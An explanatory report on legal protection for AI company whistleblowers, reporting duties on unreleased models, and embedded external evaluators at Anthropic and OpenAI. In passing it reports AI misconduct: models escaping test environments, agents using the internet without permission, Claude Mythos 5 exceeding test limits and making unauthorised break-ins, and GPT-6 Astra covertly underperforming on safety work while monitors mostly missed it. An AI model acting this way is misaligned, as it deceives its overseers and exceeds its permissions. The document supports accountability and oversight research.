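Staff at private companies can use the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report securities violations to the SEC and lets those who suffer retaliation recover double their lost pay. An Anthropic employee can now use both Dodd-Frank and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only Sarbanes-Oxley protects her if she tells only her manager.

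An employee using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. These complaints follow a procedure that Congress wrote for aviation, where it has sometimes been very slow. Wilson and colleagues describe how the investigation of a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, took nearly four years. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, however, an employee can go to federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days.

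The listing has also made Anthropic's staff less dependent on the company to sell their shares. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). But employees still lose unvested shares if the company dismisses them, and a law that protects reports about securities doesn't protect most of what they might want to say about a model.

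### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, is broader than most American law in who may speak and to whom. It covers employees, contractors, volunteers, trainees, former staff and job applicants. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection and privacy. Breaches include acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without technically violating it, and people can also report breaches that are very likely but have not happened yet.

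The EU's AI Act extended the directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned the rules for high-risk systems and did not postpone this extension. Staff can also report to a channel run by the EU's AI Office. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the channel, describe it as the first in the world devoted to AI.

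An employee can report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. Whoever receives the report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and tell her within three months what they have done about it. An outside authority can take six months in justified cases.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, including through the press. An employee qualifies if she has reported the breach to an outside authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to an outside authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing, for instance because that authority is colluding with the company.

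The usual three-month wait is close to the 90 days that security researchers give companies to repair a flaw. It also creates pressure to act, since officials know that the employee may speak publicly if they do nothing. But her right to do so depends on whether their action was "appropriate", and a court may later disagree with her on whether it was.

Confidentiality agreements can't take these rights away. An employer can't sue an employee for disclosing confidential information if she follows the directive's rules and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. If the employer dismisses her after she makes a report, it must prove that it had other good reasons.

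The directive still requires a breach, so it does not completely solve the problem of dangers that break no law. Many of the AI Act's duties apply to models a company puts on the EU market, and lawyers can argue about how far they apply to a model the company uses only internally. The directive also works through the laws of the EU's member countries, so an engineer in San Francisco can't normally rely on it just because her employer sells a chatbot in France. Google DeepMind's staff in London can't normally rely on it either, because Britain has left the EU, but British law has its own protections for people who report dangers to health and safety.

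### What Congress is considering

Three proposals in Congress would protect AI employees across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, contains its own version of these protections.

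None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. The defence bill offers the best chance, because Congress passes one every year, and legislators were still negotiating this year's. But they often drop amendments before the final vote.

Grassley's bill would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. Adding national security would help people who report dangers such as a model that a foreign government could easily steal. The bill would also stop companies from using NDAs against whistleblowers or forcing them into arbitration. The defence amendment would cover contractors as well. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, support all three proposals but see three weaknesses in them.

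The proposals would make an NDA unenforceable against someone who has already reported a danger, but would not punish a company for writing an illegally broad one. An employee who does not know her rights may therefore obey it. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who believed that going to the government "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed with the company". Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's rule, under which a gag clause can be illegal even if nobody challenges it. SB 53 already forbids frontier companies from adopting such clauses, but only where they restrict reports by covered employees.

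The second weakness is that the proposals leave out people the company does not pay. Companies invite outside researchers to attack their models, and academics test them for free. A company can't fire these people, but it can close their accounts or threaten to sue them. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to remove someone, but they worry that a company could use those terms against a researcher who found something inconvenient. Legitimate researchers would be hard to distinguish from criminals, who also look for ways around a model's safeguards and might claim to be researchers when caught.

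Ganz and Koch's last concern is equity. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court restored only an engineer's salary after an illegal dismissal, she would recover roughly half of what she had lost. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably compensate her for lost equity too, but people deciding whether to risk their savings want more certainty. An explicit rule would cost honest companies almost nothing, since they could still cancel equity for legitimate reasons.

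Many AI engineers in the United States have visas that depend on their jobs, so a dismissal may force them to leave the country before a court hears their case. Ganz and Koch suggest letting them stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe what they reported is true.

### Ana tells four people

Suppose Ana works on safety testing at a listed company in San Francisco that is subject to SB 53. She finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a virus that could kill thousands of people. The company has broken no law that she knows of. She tells her manager, then a regulator, then METR and finally a journalist. This table shows when the law would protect her from retaliation, and how this would differ if she worked in the EU.

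| Whom Ana tells | California law | Federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes, if her job includes handling such risks | Only if she reports suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law |
| A regulator | Yes, on the same condition, for the attorney general or a federal authority | Only if she reports suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law |
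| METR | No | No | Not normally |
| A journalist | No | No | Only if she meets the conditions for public disclosure |

Ana has a good case in California when she tells her manager, because help with biological weapons is on SB 53's list and could kill far more than 50 people. She should keep a dated copy of her warning, if company rules allow it, since she may later have to show that the warning contributed to her dismissal. An engineer on the product team who found the same thing by accident might have no protection for telling a manager.

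If the manager does nothing, Ana can go to the attorney general without waiting. Federal law would protect her only if the danger also revealed something like fraud, for example if the company had told investors that its models could not help with weapons. If Congress passed Grassley's bill, she could report the danger itself to a federal regulator. In the EU, she could report a suspected breach of the AI Act if the company was about to release the model without the assessment of this risk that the Act requires.

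METR might understand the finding better than any official, but telling METR is legally riskier. If Ana's employer has authorised her to discuss the model with METR, she doesn't need whistleblower law, but without that authorisation she may be breaking her NDA. In the EU she could argue that telling an outside evaluator met the conditions for public disclosure, but that would be an unusual use of a rule meant mainly for disclosures to the press.

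Ana has the least protection when she calls the journalist. In the United States, the newspaper could usually publish what she disclosed, but her company could dismiss her and perhaps sue her. In the EU, the company's plan to release the model next week could count as an imminent danger if she reasonably believed the release would break EU law. If the company planned only to keep testing the model in a secure laboratory, she would probably have to report to an authority and wait before calling the journalist.

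Ana would have less protection in California if her concern were the model from the earlier examples, which identifies anonymous writers. A government could use the model to find and kill hundreds of dissidents, but the model would not be helping with one of the listed weapons, escaping control or acting without human oversight. SB 53 would therefore not protect her even if she told only her own manager, unless the company had also broken a law. She might have more protection in the EU, because identifying people from their writing can breach privacy law, which the directive covers.

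Even if an employee reports to California's attorney general, the public might not learn what the report contains. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records because they could expose secrets or endanger people. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed, with details combined and names removed.

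## Can formal disclosure replace leaks?

If companies reported regularly on their unreleased models, fewer employees would have to choose between silence and a leak. Researchers have proposed such reports, and California and the European Union already require some of them. Since October 2026, outside evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic.

### Proposals for reporting on unreleased models

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on every model they use for privileged work such as AI research, in four areas. Under capabilities, a company would say how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones and what share of its computing power the internal models use. Under usage, it would say which tasks the models do and whether they work alone for minutes or for days. Under safety, it would describe its monitoring, how hard it had tried to evade it, and how the models scored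 on tests of monitorability. Under governance, it would say who may use the models, what they may not be used for and how staff can report problems.

Because companies might find the whole list burdensome, Charnock and colleagues picked four questions to start with:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what would it do if it saw one?
- Broadly, how do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
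- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The first question covers what a company is looking for, not what it has found. In July, an anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that the company's models had escaped from test environments. A company could answer all four questions without mentioning such an incident. Charnock and colleagues think that disclosing recent incidents would help outsiders judge how common and serious they are. Given the events of 2026, incident disclosure belongs on the short list.

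They propose a new report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. This would matter most at companies that wait a long time before releasing their models. By Buck's count, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, so it would have had to describe the model's abilities about three times before the release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, so a quarterly report might not have come any sooner. Companies could also rush their reports if they had to write them often. One remedy is to match each report's length to the size of the change, from a short confirmation after a quiet quarter to a full report after a big jump in ability.

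Stix and colleagues propose that companies report earlier but to fewer people. A company would write a system card before it began using a model internally, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Officials could then object before the risk began, but the public would learn nothing. The proposal also suggests that governments could offer companies energy or better security in return for openness, which might win their agreement without a new law. OpenAI dismissed one of the co-authors, Mikita Balesni, the following year.

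Both proposals allow companies to keep some information secret. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the methods a company uses to train a model to behave well, which seldom help an attacker, from the details of its monitors, which could help a person or a model evade them. The company could publish the training methods and send the monitoring details to regulators or evaluators through secure channels. If the details would embarrass the company, the evaluators could agree to keep their review confidential. That might make the company more candid with them, but it wouldn't help an employee who thinks the public should know.

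Reporting rules can also backfire. A company that has to publish whatever it finds may search less thoroughly, and one with poor safeguards may excuse them by pointing to a rival's worse ones. Outsiders would struggle to check the reports. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false written claim may later be discovered. But for an unreleased model, the person who discovers it will often be an employee, so the reports would be more reliable at companies whose staff are free to contradict them.

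### What companies must already report

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for company staff, sets out the main duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The code explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta has not and must show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Both SB 53 and the code set deadlines for reporting incidents.

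| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | EU AI Office |
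| EU code | A death | 10 days | EU AI Office |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | EU AI Office |

The EU code also requires an update at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that includes the root cause and chain of events. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but allows 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

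None of these deadlines is for telling the public. They also might not have applied in May, when one OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. Nobody had been hurt and no outside company was yet known to be a victim, so OpenAI could have argued that there was nothing to report. Rules that define an incident by its harm usually don't cover the early signs that staff notice.

Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Charnock and colleagues describe these reports as confidential. Under the EU code, a company describes how it has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models. Neither set of rules specifies which facts about internal use the public should get.

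Kodama and Chen list no duty to publish figures on monitorability. The EU code says evaluators should have adequate access to a model, which may include its chain of thought, so they may be able to measure monitorability themselves. OpenAI went further than these rules appear to require when it told the public that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they break it. A company could therefore make a voluntary promise enforceable by writing it into its framework, such as a promise to publish monitorability results for every new model. But the risk of fines also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

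The rules would do little for Ana, the engineer whose model can identify anonymous writers. Her discovery does not fall under the catastrophic risks listed in SB 53, or under the EU code's four main risks, which are similar but include harmful manipulation. Legislators can list only the dangers they have thought of. Charnock and colleagues' question about abilities is broader, but it covers only "relevant domains", and the company would decide what is relevant. A better form would also include a question about which abilities had surprised the company's own staff.

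These reports also would not have helped Satrajit Chatterjee, who thought Google had exaggerated an advance in chip design. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk but does not forbid exaggerated claims about how well a product works.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about whether the company's monitors cover all its uses or how staff respond to an alarm. The companies controlled much of the publicity about these tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers'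 findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. METR would see this information and publish its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools.

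The publishing terms appear in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement. Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

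OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. The terms for both are described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

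| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally |
| What the company can keep out | Information in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
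| What evaluators can say about the limits | Whether each redaction was justified | How redactions affect their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected their conclusions |

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also let the company ask evaluators to delay publication. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than independent assessment.

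In September Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but said it didn't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI might fairly answer that the pilot is only a first phase, since OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

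The restriction on internal-only models matters most, because the public knows least about those models and they are what Mills's anonymous sources described in November. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model is hard to contain, it can't publish the result, but it will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. That is an improvement on 2022, when, by Helen Toner's account, OpenAI's outside directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter.

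The two companies also treat conversations with staff differently. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A similar rule at OpenAI might have prevented the argument over what Tomek Korbak was allowed to tell METR while he worked there. At OpenAI, Apollo can publish claims based on what employees say only if the company formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. This prevents mistaken remarks from becoming official findings, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true remark by refusing to confirm it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI refused.

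### Are the evaluators independent enough?

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not independent enough, had too few staff, and had only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some company staff. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

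The staff shortage may be the easiest of these problems to solve, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's ties to the companies are a reason for caution, but it has still published harsh reviews. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Anthropic can send the team away, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

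A company can also turn down an evaluator at the start. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute published a report on tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's own analysis followed 80 days later. In between, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A voluntary system would let a company do this to avoid more bad publicity, though the refusal doesn't show that Anthropic had that motive.

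Still, the public learned about Mythos 5's behaviour without a leak. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models exceeded their intended limits. Working with outsiders can also lead a company to examine its own records more closely. Anthropic noticed the fourth of its unauthorised break-ins only because it was collecting transcripts for METR.

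### What did the public version of Anthropic's report leave out?

METR's reviews of Anthropic make it possible to compare what a company publishes with what it knows. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its most capable models with some passages redacted, and METR saw the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

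Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable of such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The redacted and full versions therefore reached the same conclusion, but the redactions made one of the reasons for it look stronger than it was. The reason matters because a company can't rely for long on its models' limited ability. If the July models were safe because monitors would have caught them, similar monitors might also catch the next model, but if they were safe because they weren't good enough at causing harm, a more capable model could be dangerous with no other change.

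An employee who knew about the withheld examples would have had a good reason to want them published. Readers learned from the review that the monitoring was weaker than it looked, which made a leak less necessary, but they still can't tell how much weaker. Anthropic could also have blocked the whole review, because the reviewers worked under older terms that gave the company a veto. It made no redactions and asked only for minor changes.

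On 5 November METR published a deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact anything non-public, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

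In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July had been low. But it also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this 113 days after 15 July, longer than the 90 days that Charnock and colleagues would allow between reports.

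METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers lose little by relying on a trustworthy summary of evidence that points clearly one way, but when experts can't agree on what the evidence means, other experts would want to see it for themselves.

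Redactions don't always matter this much. For a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages withheld from the public and thought that publishing them would have added little. The difference shows that readers can learn little from the number of redactions unless someone who has read the redacted passages explains how much they matter. It doesn't show that Anthropic had become more secretive, because the speed of AI research is more commercially sensitive than sabotage risk.

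### The companies' own channels

An employee who trusts the company to act on her concern may not need to leak it. Signatories to the EU code are expected to let staff challenge decisions about risk, maintain channels for raising concerns, and remind workers every year of the company's whistleblower policy. A company can partly meet the last of these by publishing the policy on its website.

Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's published policy as evidence that companies can safely reveal how they handle staff concerns. But neither a published policy nor Anthropic's top rating from the Future of Life Institute shows how well a channel for raising concerns works in practice. Shane Jones, for example, disputed Microsoft's claim that its channels were robust. Companies could publish how many concerns staff raised each year, how long the answers took and how often a concern changed a decision.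 These figures could still be hard to interpret. If nobody at a company of 5,000 people raised a concern all year, staff might have been satisfied, afraid or unaware of the channel. Evaluators working in the same building could ask staff why they hadn't raised any.

### When companies publish bad news themselves

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which describes a fault in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. No leak or outside report appears to have forced the disclosure. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with some kinds of safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was supposed to improve AI capabilities, and about 10% when it was supposed to improve safety. The earlier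 GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the tasks, which included teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought Astra would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

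Publishing this two months after launching the model was embarrassing for OpenAI. Outside researchers learned from it that Astra might quietly spoil their safety experiments, and rivals found little in it to copy. It is also better evidence of OpenAI's openness than the company's September disclosure about Astra's monitorability, which came two days after a leak on the same subject. OpenAI must have let the staff who noticed the problem investigate it and tell the public, which is what employees in many of the earlier disputes had wanted.

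One such report shows that a company is willing to publish some unwelcome findings, but not what share of them it publishes. A company might also release a moderately embarrassing result to earn trust while holding back a worse one, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did so here.

Evaluators with good access to a company's records could estimate the share of incidents it publishes with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose a company publishes 12 incidents in a year. Evaluators search its records without consulting the published list and find 10 incidents, 4 of which the company had published. If the company published the same 40% of all its incidents, it had about 30 in total and left about 18 unpublished.

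The estimate assumes that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. But dramatic incidents that leave clear traces are likely to be on both, so the true total would probably be higher than 30. The evaluators would also need permission to publish the number, which contains no information about how any model works.

Neither list would include anything the company never recorded as an incident. Suppose Ana, while testing something else, notices that her model can identify anonymous writers, and tells only her manager. The model has broken no rule and set off no alarm. Six evaluators searching millions of transcripts would be unlikely to find this ability unless Ana were free to tell them where to look.
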